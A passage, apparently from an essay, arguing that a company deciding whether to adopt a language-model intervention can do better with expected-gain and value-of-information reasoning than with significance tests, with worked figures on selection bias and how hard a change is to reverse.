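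At a threshold of 20%, where L is 0.25, the quieter intervention gains 0.0088 per question with a standard error of 0.0058, so the 95% interval includes zero. But if nothing else is known about the intervention, the chance that it is an improvement is about 93%. A company that kept the old version because the result wasn't significant would probably be choosing the worse one.

We can use the same figures to estimate the value of more data. If the company adopts the intervention, there is a 7% chance that this is a mistake, probably a small one. Averaged over all possibilities, the loss is about 0.00016 correct answers per question. For a service that will answer ten million questions, knowing for certain whether to adopt the intervention would therefore be worth about 1,600 correct answers, which could easily justify another test. It would be worth less than two correct answers to a service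 that will answer only 10,000 questions.

This argument is persuasive, but the measured gain can exceed the expected gain. Developers often try many interventions and keep the best. If they tried 20 that did nothing, each with a standard error of 0.018, the best would show a gain of about 0.034 on average, but the expected gain from adopting it would be zero. The statisticians who oppose significance tests for net benefit accept part of this point, since they want good statistical evidence that a risk model works before anyone compares its net benefit with the alternatives. For a language model, testing the chosen intervention on new questions removes the exaggeration.

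The case for requiring a margin is strongest when a change is hard to reverse. A company can switch a filter off within minutes, so it loses little by adopting the filter now and continuing to test it. But it can't recall a model whose weights it has published, and customers who have rebuilt their products around a new version may be unable to go back. Unlike the doctor, the company can often delay such a change to test it further.

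Suppose the company could not reverse the quieter intervention once adopted and expects to use it for a year. Each question during a delay loses an expected 0.0088 correct answers, while a test that settled the matter would save 0.00016 on each later question. Waiting is worthwhile if the test takes less than about 2% of the year, or roughly a week. If the company could reverse the change without loss, it should adopt the intervention immediately and run the same test afterwards. A significance test would give the same answer in both cases, because its result doesn't depend on how long a delay would last or whether the company could undo its decision.
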